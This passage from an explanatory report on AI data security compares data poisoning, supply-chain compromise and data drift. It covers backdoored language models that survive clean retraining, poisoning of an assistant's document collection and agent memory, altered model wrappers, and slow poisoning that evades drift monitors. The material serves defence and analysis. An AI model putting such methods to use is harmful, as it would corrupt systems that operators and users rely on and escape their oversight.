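Users can also poison a system's data. If the malware company adds a button for reporting false alarms and retrains the detector on the reports, a malware writer can buy a licence and report his own programs as harmless. Repeated over many rounds of retraining, this can also change the model gradually. It is a supply-chain compromise if customers count as suppliers, as they do under the 2026 guidance from NCSC-NZ and its partners, which includes data that an organisation collects itself. Customers are not suppliers in the ordinary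 sense, because they pay the company rather than provide it with a component. The ordinary sense is more useful here because the company cannot get its customers' reports from another supplier and has to defend itself by checking them.

### Supply-chain compromise without poisoning

A supply-chain compromise can also happen without data poisoning. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to the public index of Python software under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks. People who installed PyTorch's test version for Linux over the following days received the fake component instead of the real one. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) reports that the incident let attackers steal SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers.

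In December 2024, attackers inserted malicious code into official releases of Ultralytics, a Python library for computer vision. Anyone who installed those releases unknowingly mined cryptocurrency for the attackers.

Both incidents hit AI developers through components they trusted, so both are supply-chain compromises. Neither is data poisoning, because the malicious code was meant to steal credentials in one case and to use processors in the other, and the victims' models would have learned the same rules as before. But code that runs on a training machine can usually read and change the training files, so an investigator who finds a tampered package still has to check the data.

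### A model that someone else poisoned

Many organisations download a trained model and adapt it rather than training one from scratch. If the model's developer unknowingly trained it on poisoned documents that planted a backdoor, the developer suffered data poisoning, and each organisation that uses the model suffers a supply-chain compromise. Because both terms correctly describe the same backdoor, an incident report has to state whose point of view it takes.

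Users are in a worse position than the developer because they usually can't inspect the training data, and ordinary tests may not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, and almost never ran the attacker's command when the trigger was absent. Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove the backdoor, which survived three stages of such training. The same organisation did all the training in that experiment, but a company that adapts somebody else's model with its own clean data is in much the same situation.

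### A benign model in altered packaging

The attack that Arif and colleagues call conjunctive poisoning alters two files that usually come with a published language model, but leaves the model's parameters and training data unchanged. One file is a wrapper, which is code that formats the user's question and processes the model's answer. The other is a configuration file that holds settings for that code. The altered wrapper changed the model's finished answer, for example by adding a line of text, but only if a hidden marker in the wrapper and certain values in the configuration file matched. Neither file was meant to look suspicious on its own. Arif and colleagues tested the attack on fifteen text and image models.

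This attack is a supply-chain compromise because the attacker publishes the altered bundle on a site such as Hugging Face, where other developers download it in good faith. It most resembles the tampered download package in the malware example. Despite its name, it is not data poisoning, because nobody modifies anything that a model learns from, and it is not model poisoning, because the parameters are intact. Arif and colleagues list data poisoning as a different class of attack in their own comparison.

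A weak point of the demonstration is that the hidden behaviour needs a secret key that is in neither published file, so somebody has to supply it on the computer where the model runs. An attacker who only uploads files to a public site ordinarily could not do that. The broader observation, which does not depend on the key, is that developers who verify a model's parameters often leave the files around it unchecked, and those files can determine what the user sees.

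### Poisoning beyond training data

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide the life of a language-model system into eight stages and find that writers now use "poisoning" for attacks on at least seven kinds of target: initial training data, data for later alignment training, document collections, tool descriptions, an agent's memory, test sets and monitoring logs. They conclude that the word alone no longer identifies an attack.

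Two of these objects, the collection of documents an assistant searches and an agent's memory, matter most here because an attacker can poison them without any training. Suppose the malware company gives its analysts an assistant that looks up threat reports before it answers a question. An attacker adds a false report to the collection, written so that the search finds it whenever an analyst asks about a certain file. The assistant now gives wrong answers about that file, though its model hasn't changed. An agent's memory, the notes it keeps from one session to the next, is open to the same kind of attack, because a false note saved in one session can affect what the agent does in later ones.

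Neither case is data poisoning as defined here, because the definition requires data that a model learns from. The distinction matters in practice because the company can delete a false report or note and the effect should stop, whereas deleting a poisoned training file does not change a model that has already learned from it. Whether either case involves the supply chain again depends on the source. A false report from a purchased subscription came from a supplier, but a false note that a user planted in conversation did not.

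Hashemi Natanzi and Tang separate poisoning and supply-chain compromise into different families of attack by what the attacker can reach. Poisoners need access to data or fine-tuning, while supply-chain attackers need control of a component. Adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour) and the files that describe tools still appear under both. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn against treating the families as mutually exclusive, since real attacks often combine several.

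### What hashes and signatures catch

A hash or signature can detect changes made to data after it was created, but not data that were already bad, like the mislabelled files in the malware feed. To protect against split-view poisoning, curators must therefore hash each image when they first see it. If the curators of COYO-700M had downloaded every image again on release day and hashed those copies, an image that an attacker had already replaced would have received a valid hash.

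Hash checks also discard good data, because a website that resizes or compresses an image changes its hash. Carlini and colleagues compared the images they had downloaded for Conceptual Captions 3M in 2018 with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A developer who applied the check strictly would have lost the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still available. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep most of them. However, an attacker could evade this check, because it is possible to alter an image in a harmful way without changing its perceptual hash.

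The table applies the same test to the cases above. It uses "supply chain" in the broad sense, which does not require a breach at the supplier.

| Case | Data poisoning? | Supply chain? | Would a hash or signature check reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image replaced after listing (split-view) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the hash is older than the change |
| False edit in a snapshot (frontrunning) | Yes | Yes | No |
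| Comments on crawled pages | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee falsifies stored labels | Yes | No | Yes, unless the employee can also sign |
| Customers send false reports | Yes | No | No |
| Fake PyTorch component, 2022 | No | Yes | Yes, against the real component's hash |
| Infected Ultralytics releases, 2024 | No | Yes | No, against hashes published with those releases |
| Downloaded model with a backdoor | Yes, for its developer | Yes, for its users | No, if the developer signed it after training |
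| Altered wrapper, benign model | No | Yes | Only against the original wrapper |

A hash check detects only changes made after the hash was recorded, so it catches some cases of both data poisoning and supply-chain compromise and misses others.

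## What is data drift, and does it belong among security risks?

Data drift is a change in the mix of files, which statisticians describe with probabilities. Every file may still be genuine, so a hash check finds nothing wrong.

### Three ways the data can change

Let x be the measurements that the malware detector takes from a file and y the correct verdict. P(x) is the probability that an incoming file has the measurements x, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is the correct verdict on a file with those measurements. Their product is the joint distribution, the probability of each combination of measurements and verdict:

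P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

The joint distribution also equals P(y) × P(x|y), where P(y) gives the proportions of malicious and harmless files and P(x|y) describes what files of each kind look like. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines the main types of shift by which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. In the earlier toy example, the harmless training files made 1 to 4 suspicious calls and the malicious ones made 7 to 10. Thresholds of 5, 6 and 7 all sort those files correctly, so there was no basis in the data for choosing among them. Suppose that files with 5 or 6 calls are always malicious but were too rare to appear in the training data. If they become common, a detector with a threshold of 7 misses all of them, even though their correct label has not changed.

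In label shift, as *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) defines it, P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. Suppose 10% of malicious files and 5% of harmless ones use a certain compression tool. While half of all incoming files are malicious, the probability that a file with this tool is malicious is

(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.67

If malware falls to a tenth of incoming files, the same calculation gives 0.18. The best verdict on these files changes from malicious to harmless, even though neither malware nor harmless software looks any different from before.

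In concept drift, P(y|x) itself changes because the meaning of the measurements changes. For example, analysts might decide that browser add-ons that record browsing history, which they used to label harmless, are malicious. The add-ons arrive in the same numbers as before, but the detector's classification of them is now wrong. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest type of shift for any system that learns from examples, because no method can prepare for arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

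The new malware family from the earlier sections, whose samples make only two suspicious calls, could cause either concept drift or covariate shift, depending on what the detector measures. If it only counts suspicious calls, a count of 2 used to mean a harmless file and now sometimes means malware, so P(y|x) has changed, which is concept drift. If it also records which of the computer's own tools a file uses, the new family may show a combination that no earlier file had. That combination always indicated malware, so only P(x) has changed, which is covariate shift.

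The names are not standard either. NSA and its partners use "data drift" and "distribution shift" as synonyms for a change in the distribution of a system's inputs, P(x). But their merger example is mainly concept drift, which this definition leaves out. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) uses "concept drift" for changes in the inputs as well as in their relation to the labels. It also counts abrupt changes as drift, along with gradual, incremental and recurring ones. Two teams that both report "drift" may therefore have measured different things.

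### The population stability index

A common way to measure a change in P(x) comes from banking. Banks use the population stability index to check whether current customers still resemble the ones in the data behind a credit model. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe it as the most widely used measure of its kind. It divides the inputs into groups and compares each group's expected share e, from the original data, with its actual share a, from recent data:

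PSI = sum over all groups of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose the malware company sorts files by their number of suspicious calls. The shares of the three groups move from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the training data to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 this month:

| Suspicious calls | Expected share e | Actual share a | a − e | ln(a / e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| 3 to 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
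| 7 or more | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.139 |

The index is 0.102 + 0.139, or about 0.24. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no product is negative, and a rise in one group cannot cancel a fall in another.

Conventions differ on whether 0.24 is a large change. Du Pisanie and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that counts anything below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change and anything higher as a substantial one. By that rule 0.24 is a small change, although the share of files with seven or more suspicious calls has doubled. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) uses a threshold of 0.2, which he describes as the standard industry setting, and at that threshold the same files would set off an alarm.

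Fixed thresholds also don't adjust for sample size. Even if nothing has changed, random variation makes the index average about (k − 1)/m, where k is the number of groups and m the number of new records, provided the original dataset is much larger. With ten groups and 50 new records, this average is 0.18, just below Singh's threshold.

Singh's experiment shows the effect by simulating 30 days of monitoring without drift, using a dataset about people's incomes and ten groups for each feature. With 50 records a day, the index gave a false alarm on all 30 days. That fell to an average of 12.2 days with 150 records a day, 1.6 with 200, and none with 300. This is one preprint on one dataset, and part of it is doubtful. It reports that a stricter threshold substantially reduced false alarms for other tests, but its tables give identical figures with and without the stricter threshold. The result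 for the index is more credible because it agrees with the arithmetic.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes calculating a standard error for the index instead of using fixed thresholds. That would help with small samples, but in very large ones statistical tests detect changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank compares two samples of 100,000 customers and finds that the share of men has moved from 50% to 50.5%. By a standard test, a difference that large would have only a 0.15% probability if the population had stayed the same, yet few bankers would rebuild a model because of it.

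The formula fails if a group is empty in one of the two datasets, because the index is then infinite. This could easily happen with malware, where a new file type may have had no examples in the training data.

### Why input statistics miss concept drift

The index compares only the shares of different inputs, so it does not depend on the correct verdicts. When the analysts reclassify the browser add-ons, every group keeps its share and the index is 0, but the detector is now wrong about every add-on. A better formula for comparing inputs would not help. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that some concept shifts leave the distribution of the data unchanged if one ignores the labels.

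An index calculated for one feature at a time can also miss changes in the inputs themselves. Suppose half of the training files have a valid signature and few suspicious calls, while the other half have no signature and many suspicious calls. Later, the signed files have many suspicious calls and the unsigned files have few. Each feature still divides the files in half, so both indexes are 0, although no current file has the same combination of features as any training file.

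To detect concept drift, an operator has to compare the model's verdicts with correct ones. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same division, testing features for changes in P(x) and prediction errors for changes in P(y|x). But correct verdicts often arrive late. A bank that predicts whether customers will default within a year has to wait a year to find out. The malware company has to wait until an analyst examines the file or a customer's computer is infected.

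*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that compare inputs and labels jointly, using a table of about 137.5 million rows from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol. The most consistent method, maximum mean discrepancy, converts each record into a long list of numbers and compares the averages of the old and new records. When the researchers added strong artificial drift, it detected 80.4% of the drift and gave false alarms 3.2% of the time. It was unreliable when the drift altered 0.57% of records or fewer. The table had no real outcomes, so the researchers constructed the labels. The experiment therefore shows that the method works at this scale, but it does not measure how much real drift harms a recommendation system.

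### A hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examines a case of natural drift in 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario, taken between January 2016 and December 2020. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage became frequent, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses.

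The researchers ran a model that predicts 14 conditions from an X-ray and compared four ways of monitoring it. The first tracked accuracy, mainly with AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen image with a condition a higher score than one without it. The other three didn't need correct labels and compared recent images with earlier ones, recent model outputs with earlier ones, or both together. For the pandemic, each comparison used 500 images from each of two periods separated by a 30-day gap.

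AUROC stayed roughly stable through the first wave of COVID-19. Comparing images and outputs together detected the data drift, though with a delay. The researchers conclude that monitoring accuracy is a poor substitute for monitoring the data directly.

The researchers also created artificial drift by adding extra patients of one kind to a sample of 4,000 images. The combined method detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it took a 30% increase, and they could not explain the difference. The method detected a 40% increase in male patients with 4,000 images, but with 500 images it did not detect any of the increases they tried. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, so the warning could come too late.

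The AUROC may have stayed stable because the model performed just as well on the new patients, in which case the alarm was correct but not urgent. Or the labels may have been wrong. Kore and colleagues warn that drift can also affect automatic labelling, and they used software to extract their own labels from radiologists' reports. The experiment shows that the data changed, but it can't show whether the change made the model less safe.

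In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether a drift alarm indicates harm. They altered the numbers an X-ray model uses internally to represent an image, without changing the model's outputs. A monitor of the internal numbers raised the alarm in all six of these tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. When they distorted the images in 30 ordinary ways, such as blurring or rotation, the internal monitor raised the alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%.

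These were controlled tests rather than observations of a working hospital, and both main models fell short of the accuracy the researchers had required in advance. But two models with higher accuracy gave the same result for the harmless alterations. A drift alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but by itself it isn't evidence of harm, let alone an attack.

### Twelve years of Android malware

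Drift does far more damage in malware detection. For *McNdroid* (2026), Kamol, Lopez and colleagues collected 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015, and trained detectors only on the apps from 2013. They scored the detectors by F1, which is high only when a detector finds most of the malware and raises few false alarms. One standard detector, which examined an app's code and permissions without running it, scored 91.6 out of 100 on apps from 2014. Its average score fell to 40.3 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and to 35.7 on apps from 2018 to 2025.

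The detector's AUROC fell much less than its F1, from 98.4 to 84.0. It still tended to rank malware above harmless apps, so part of the fall in F1 probably came from a threshold that no longer suited newer apps, or from a change in the share of malware. AUROC measures only how a model ranks cases and does not depend on the threshold, which may also help explain the stable AUROC in the hospital study.

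Retraining helps with data drift but does not solve it. When Kamol and colleagues gave one adaptive method correct labels for 400 apps a month, it scored 95.9 for 2014, 87.0 for 2016 and 2017, and 70.5 for the later years.

The size of the decline depends on the test. *Moirae* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the CL-Malware detector fell from 92.46% on apps from 2017 to 61.50% on apps from 2021. *MARD* (2026) reports 71.43% for 2021 with the same detector. Both papers present rival systems, which is a reason to emphasise the decline. *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android apps, also shows stronger drift than an older dataset.

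The rival systems use groups of AI agents that interpret an app's behaviour instead of matching it to labelled examples. *Moirae* reports accuracy of about 87% to 92% in every year from 2017 to 2021, although by 2021 its system found only about 77% of the malware. This suggests that general-purpose models may cope better with drift, but the comparison may be unfair. The agents' underlying models were probably trained after 2021, so the test apps may not have been as new to them as to the older detectors.

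All of these studies test detectors on apps collected in the past. A company that retrains its detector every month and also uses other defences would probably see a smaller decline in performance.

### The case for including drift

The main argument for treating drift as a security risk is that it reduces the accuracy that security measures protect. If a malware detector misses a malicious file, the customer's computer becomes infected whether the error came from poisoned training data or a new malware family.

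Another argument is that unnoticed drift can hide an attack. Suppose the company checks 1,000 confirmed malicious files every month and its detector normally misses 2% of them, or about 20. Random variation would usually change that number by about four. If an attacker then causes another 20 misses, the total of 40 is far outside the normal range. But if drift has already raised the miss rate to 20%, the monthly total is about 200, give or take 13, and another 20 would look like ordinary variation. Frequent false alarms have a similar effect because, as Singh points out, engineers who see drift warnings every day may start to ignore them.

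### The case against

The first objection is that drift has no adversary. NSA and its partners use the US intelligence community's definition of data security, which is protecting data from "unauthorized discovery, access, use, modification, and/or destruction". Drift can occur without any of these. When a new disease spreads through a city, the hospital's X-rays change, but nobody has done anything to its data without permission. On this view, drift is a reliability problem, and NIST's catalogue of attacks does not include it.

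Data drift has no adversary, but that does not rule it out as a security risk, since security teams also plan for fires and power cuts. The definition describes the protection of data, but the guidance is also meant to keep the outcomes of AI systems accurate, which requires more than protecting data.

The second objection is that security controls don't prevent drift. Encryption, access restrictions and digital signatures can all work perfectly while the world changes, and the main remedies are new data, new labels and retraining. That is true, but security teams also use measures that detect problems without preventing them, such as monitoring a network for intruders. Comparing current inputs with past ones is a similar measure, and it can reveal attacks as well as drift.

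### Testing both sides on malware

In malware detection, attackers cause drift by inventing new malware. They don't need access to the training data, and they may never have heard of the detector. The first objection is weak here because there is an adversary, even though the target is the customer's computer rather than the model.

Attackers do not cause all of the drift. Kamol and colleagues measured how far malware and harmless apps had each moved from their 2013 patterns, using a measure with the same formula as the population stability index. The harmless apps had moved further, which the researchers attribute to changes in Android's programming interfaces and in how developers write apps. A detector would therefore become outdated even if malware stayed the same, because it would start to misjudge harmless apps.

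The second objection is stronger. Nobody can stop strangers from writing new malware, and better protection of the company's data would not help the detector recognise it. The company needs fresh, correctly labelled samples, whether the change came from criminals or from an Android update.

The two sides agree more than it seems once we consider what the AI system is for. When a malware detector drifts, its customers become directly less secure, so drift is a security risk for them whatever its cause. When a film recommender drifts, people get worse suggestions, which is a reliability problem, though its operators still have a reason to monitor drift because it could hide an attack. In the hospital, the main risk is to patients' safety.

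This also explains why drift appears in the 2025 guidance. Two of its three examples, the new malware and the merger, concern AI systems that detect threats. For many of its readers, such as defence contractors, a wrong output can also be a security problem in itself. Including drift makes sense for them, but drift is not necessarily a security risk in every AI system.

### When a supplier changes its data

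Drift can also come from a supplier's legitimate update, such as the one described earlier to the software that counts suspicious calls. Suppose the software now reports calls per half-minute instead of per minute, so every count halves. The malicious files in the toy example now score between 3.5 and 5, and the harmless ones between 0.5 and 2. A detector with a threshold of 7 lets all of them through. AUROC would still be perfect, because every malicious file scores higher than every harmless one, but comparing the new inputs with earlier ones would reveal the change immediately.

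Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a similar case in banking. A credit model treats customers with more than two recent credit enquiries as high-risk. A new lender then enters the market and checks everybody's credit for marketing. Every customer now has one more enquiry and may look riskier, although nobody's actual risk has changed. The researchers distinguish this instability in a measurement from a real change in the population, and note that stability measures cannot show which one has occurred.

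The remedies differ, however. If the population has changed, the company should retrain its model on current data. If the unit has changed, it should convert the new values back to the old unit. Retraining on a mixture of old and new units would teach the model from inconsistent data, and retraining only on the new unit would let the same problem recur if the supplier switched back.

A consistency check might help here, although a signature check does not. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* describes rules from database research that require the value in one column to determine the value in another. In the earlier example of delivery distances, the distance between the same two addresses should never change. If it is 10 one week and 16 the next, the supplier has probably switched from miles to kilometres.

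New equipment can have the same effect, even if a hospital's patients stay the same. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that helps doctors check the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. When the researchers gave it images from another manufacturer's X-ray machines, their monitor detected significant drift and the model became less accurate. It was more sensitive to the manufacturer than to the patients' ages or the hospital department.

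### When a vendor updates a hosted model

Many organisations use language models hosted by a vendor, and the vendor may update a model without notice. Whether such an update counts as data drift depends on how the customer uses the model.

If the hosted model gives the final verdict on each file, an update changes the model but not the data. P(x) and P(y|x) stay the same, so the update is not data drift under any of the definitions above, even though the customer may see the same loss of accuracy that drift can cause.

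If the malware company uses the hosted model only to give each file a suspicion score, and its own detector uses that score as one of its measurements, the update does cause data drift, because the detector now receives different scores for the same files. The same update, arriving through the supply chain, can therefore be a model change for one customer and data drift for another.

The company can separate the two causes by keeping a fixed set of files and sending them to the hosted model every day. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the company should send each file several times and compare the average scores from day to day. If the scores for the fixed files change, the vendor has probably changed the model. If they stay the same while the scores for new files change, the incoming files are different.

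## Can drift be told apart from poisoning?

A company that notices a change in its data needs to know whether somebody caused the change in order to manipulate its model. NSA and its partners offer the rule of thumb that a slow change is more likely to be drift, while an abrupt and dramatic one is more likely to be an attack. They reason that drift usually begins with small losses of accuracy that grow if nobody corrects them, while attackers often want a large effect quickly.

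The agencies offer this only as an indication, saying "more likely" in both directions. They don't define how fast a change has to be to count as abrupt, and whether a change looks abrupt depends partly on how often the company measures. Suppose the share of malware that the detector misses rises by a third of a percentage point every day for 30 days. A daily chart would show a steady slope, but a company that checks once a month would see a jump of ten points.

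### Abrupt changes without an attacker

The agencies list the switch from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift, but it goes against their rule because it happens at once. Mergers, software updates and new X-ray machines, mentioned earlier as causes of drift, also often take effect on a particular day.

Researchers who study drift treat sudden change as an ordinary form of drift. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, define sudden drift as a switch from one distribution to another at a single record. Their example is a sensor network in which one sensor is suddenly damaged. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) also includes sudden drift in its classification.

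### Gradual changes with an attacker

An attacker can spread poisoning over months. In the earlier toy example, four malicious files with false "harmless" labels moved the malware detector's threshold from 7 to 9. Suppose the attacker submits one of these files each month, starting with the two that have a count of 7. The company retrains every month and keeps the old threshold unless another makes fewer errors. The threshold stays at 7 after the first file, moves to 8 after the second, stays there after the third and moves to 9 after the fourth. The attacker submits files at a constant rate, but the detector changes in steps, so a change can appear to happen at different speeds in the data and in the model's verdicts.

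In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested slow poisoning on traffic from Abilene, a US research network. They called the method "boiling frog", after the fable of a frog that doesn't notice its water heating slowly. They targeted a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood part of a network with traffic. The detector used traffic volumes on 54 links, averaged over five-minute intervals, which gave 2,016 sets of measurements a week.

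The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the main ways many quantities vary together. It kept the four strongest patterns in past traffic. For each new set of measurements, it subtracted the part that matched those patterns and raised an alarm if the remainder was large. An attacker who controlled one of the network's 12 access points could add fluctuating junk traffic along the route they planned to flood later. When the detector retrained on that traffic, its patterns shifted to include large swings on that route, so the flood left a smaller remainder.

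With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of floods. One week of poisoning doubled that rate when it added an average of 4% to the traffic on the affected links, and raised it to 24% when it added 10%. In the boiling-frog version, the attacker increased the volume by 5% each week for three weeks and then had a 50% chance of evading detection. If the increases compound, the total rise is about 16%. An operator who followed the rule about speed would probably attribute such growth to drift, and each retraining would make the next increase look more normal.

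Keeping more than four patterns did not protect the detector. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested poisoning against the same kind of detector and introduced a defence that replaced PCA with a method less sensitive to extreme values.

These experiments show that gradual poisoning can work, but they used a simple statistical model and data from one network. There is less evidence for modern neural networks. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, still lists poisoning that gradually shifts a model undetected as a direction for future research. It also describes models that keep learning as more resistant to traditional poisoning than models trained once on a fixed dataset.

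### Can a better drift detector tell them apart?

Korycki and Krawczyk use the term "adversarial concept drift" for false data that an attacker injects to imitate a real change. They argue that existing drift detectors can't identify it because the detectors measure only how much new data differ from old data. An attacker might make a model adapt to a change that never happened, or slow its adaptation to a real one. Even if analysts recognise the false records, they have already spent time on them.

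An attacker can corrupt individual records or create a group of records that form a consistent pattern. Korycki and Krawczyk consider the group more dangerous because filters that remove isolated outliers will miss it.

If a legitimate change and an attacker could both produce the same distribution of files and labels in a new release of the malware feed, no statistic that the company calculates from that release alone can show which one occurred. The statistic would have the same probability of taking each value in both cases. For example, the label on certain browser add-ons might change from "harmless" to "malicious" because analysts revised their policy or because an intruder edited the database, and the files and labels would be identical either way. The same argument applies to a series of releases, and therefore to the speed of change. Speed is useful evidence only if attackers tend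 to change the data faster than legitimate causes do, and attackers can choose how fast they work.

To distinguish drift from poisoning, Korycki and Krawczyk assume that genuine drift will become more common as data arrive, while attacks will usually make up only a small part of the data. Their detector, a neural network that learns to reconstruct typical records, signals drift when the trend in its reconstruction errors changes. It gives extreme records less weight during training, so a few poisoned ones have little influence.

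The new detector was compared with five standard drift detectors on 12 data streams, six artificial and six real, after the labels of 5% to 25% of the records were changed at random. At higher rates, classifiers that relied on the standard detectors often became little better than guessing. With the new detector, accuracy did not fall sharply on any stream, even at 25%.

This is only weak evidence that the detector can tell drift from poisoning. Random label changes resemble a careless annotator's mistakes, so the experiment tested resistance to bad labels in general. It also measured the classifier's accuracy, not how often the detector correctly identified a change as malicious. Another experiment injected up to 100 artificial patterns of 250 records each. That is at most 2.5% of any stream, which fits the assumption that attacks are small. But a new malware family also starts as a small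 group of similar files, and a detector that ignored such groups would be slow to adapt to it.

*Online AutoML* (2026) tested poisoning on data from networks of connected devices, using EDDM, a common drift detector that tracks the distance between a model's errors. When the researchers flipped labels, they found no clear overlap between the drift alarms and the altered records. They warn against treating a drift alarm as proof of poisoning. The choice of EDDM may partly explain the lack of overlap, since Korycki and Krawczyk describe it as better at detecting gradual changes than sudden ones. But neither study demonstrates a monitor that can reliably distinguish drift from poisoning.

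### Backdoors that change neither accuracy nor speed

The rule about speed is useful only if the system's performance visibly changes, and a backdoor may not change it until the trigger appears. The 250 poisoned documents in the earlier language-model experiments were also too small a share of the training text to alter its overall statistics much. The operator may therefore see no change to classify as slow or abrupt.

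A drift monitor may still flag the files that contain the trigger. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) simulated a company whose analysts inspect the files a monitor ranks as most drifted, usually the top 500. To succeed, malware had to fool the classifier and stay out of that group.

Fooling the classifier was easy. In one of the two datasets, adding 100 poisoned files to a training set of more than 22,000 made the classifier label between 87% and 100% of malware with the trigger as harmless, depending on the trigger's design. Evading the monitor as well was sometimes harder. Some monitors used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file's features and then reconstructs them. With these monitors, adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful, because the retrained autoencoder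 placed files with the trigger further from ordinary harmless ones. This effect depended on the monitor's design, so a company can't rely on it.

### How much does an abrupt alarm prove?

Most abrupt alarms may be harmless even if attacks are usually more abrupt than harmless changes. This depends on the base rate, the share of all alarms that come from attacks. In an invented example, a company investigates 1,000 alarms, of which 2% come from attacks. Of the attacks, 70% are abrupt, compared with 30% of the harmless changes. That gives 14 abrupt attacks and 294 abrupt harmless changes, so about 95% of the abrupt alarms are harmless.

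| Cause | Abrupt | Gradual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Harmless change | 294 | 686 | 980 |
| All alarms | 308 | 692 | 1,000 |

Of the 308 abrupt alarms, 14 (about 4.5%) are attacks, compared with 6 of the 692 gradual alarms (about 0.9%). The rule is informative, because an abrupt alarm is about five times as likely to be an attack. But a company that treated every abrupt alarm as an attack would be wrong more than 95% of the time, and one that dismissed every gradual alarm as drift would miss 6 of the 20 attacks.

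Attacks would have to cause 30% of all alarms for an abrupt alarm to be as likely as not to be an attack. That may be realistic for a system under constant attack, but probably not for one that monitors hospital X-rays. NCSC-NZ and its partners write that attackers are already poisoning AI training data and that research from 2025 found several affected organisations. They do not estimate how often a change in data is due to poisoning, so a company has little basis for choosing a base rate.

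The 70% figure could also change if attackers learned that defenders were looking for abrupt changes. Suppose they slow down until only 20% of attacks are abrupt. Attacks would then account for 4 of 298 abrupt alarms (1.3%) and 16 of 702 gradual alarms (2.3%), so it would be wrong to treat abrupt alarms as the more likely attacks.

### Retraining as a route for poisoning

Retraining on recent data is the standard remedy for drift, but it also lets poisoned data into a model. If the malware company mistakes poisoning for drift, it will complete the attack by retraining on the new files.

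The company that Yang and colleagues simulated updated its models by adding the most drifted files to its training set, so its drift monitor helped select the poisoned files. Checking labels would not have exposed these files, because they were harmless programs, correctly labelled, to which the attacker had added the trigger. The researchers assumed the worst case, in which every added file came from the attacker, but the route is realistic for a company that takes files from platforms where anyone can upload them.

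*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes periodic retraining, which follows a schedule, from informed retraining, which starts when a monitor detects drift. An attacker who knows the schedule can time the submission of poisoned files, much as someone who knows Wikipedia's snapshot timetable can time a false edit. If detected drift triggers retraining, an attacker can submit unusual files to make retraining start.

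The effect of poisoning also depends on whether a company retrains on its full history or only on a sliding window of recent data. If an attacker poisons 100 of the 500 files in a month's release, they make up 20% of a one-month window but only 1% of a full history of 10,000 files. However, the poison stays in the full history until somebody removes it, while the sliding window drops it after a month unless the attacker adds more.

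*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) notes that most standard defences assume only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned. It describes these defences as unsuitable for models that keep learning from successive sets of data.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses an attacker who knows the model's current state and its data but can change each dataset only by a limited amount. The attacker can either shift the average of the data or increase their spread, so a monitor that checks only averages could miss an increase in spread. The paper proposes checking each new task against earlier ones. It proves that the model still converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks. The guarantee could cover an attacker who poisons 10 of the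 first 100 tasks and 100 of the first 10,000, if the share keeps falling, but not one who poisons every tenth task indefinitely.

The company can't avoid the problem by never retraining, because its detector would become outdated, like the earlier one trained only on Android apps from 2013.

### Evidence beyond speed

The company needs information from outside the new files to tell drift from poisoning. Provenance records, for example, can show who supplied the files responsible for the change and when. If most of them came from a contributor who registered last month, the company has reason to investigate that contributor. If they came from hundreds of long-standing contributors, a new malware family is a more plausible explanation.

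Provenance can't establish intent. A new contributor may honestly submit unusual files, and an attacker may use many accounts. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that individual poisoned records, especially from several sources, may be harder to detect than one large batch. Provenance records may also be incomplete. According to NCSC-NZ and its partners, methods for tracking every change since a dataset's creation are still in development.

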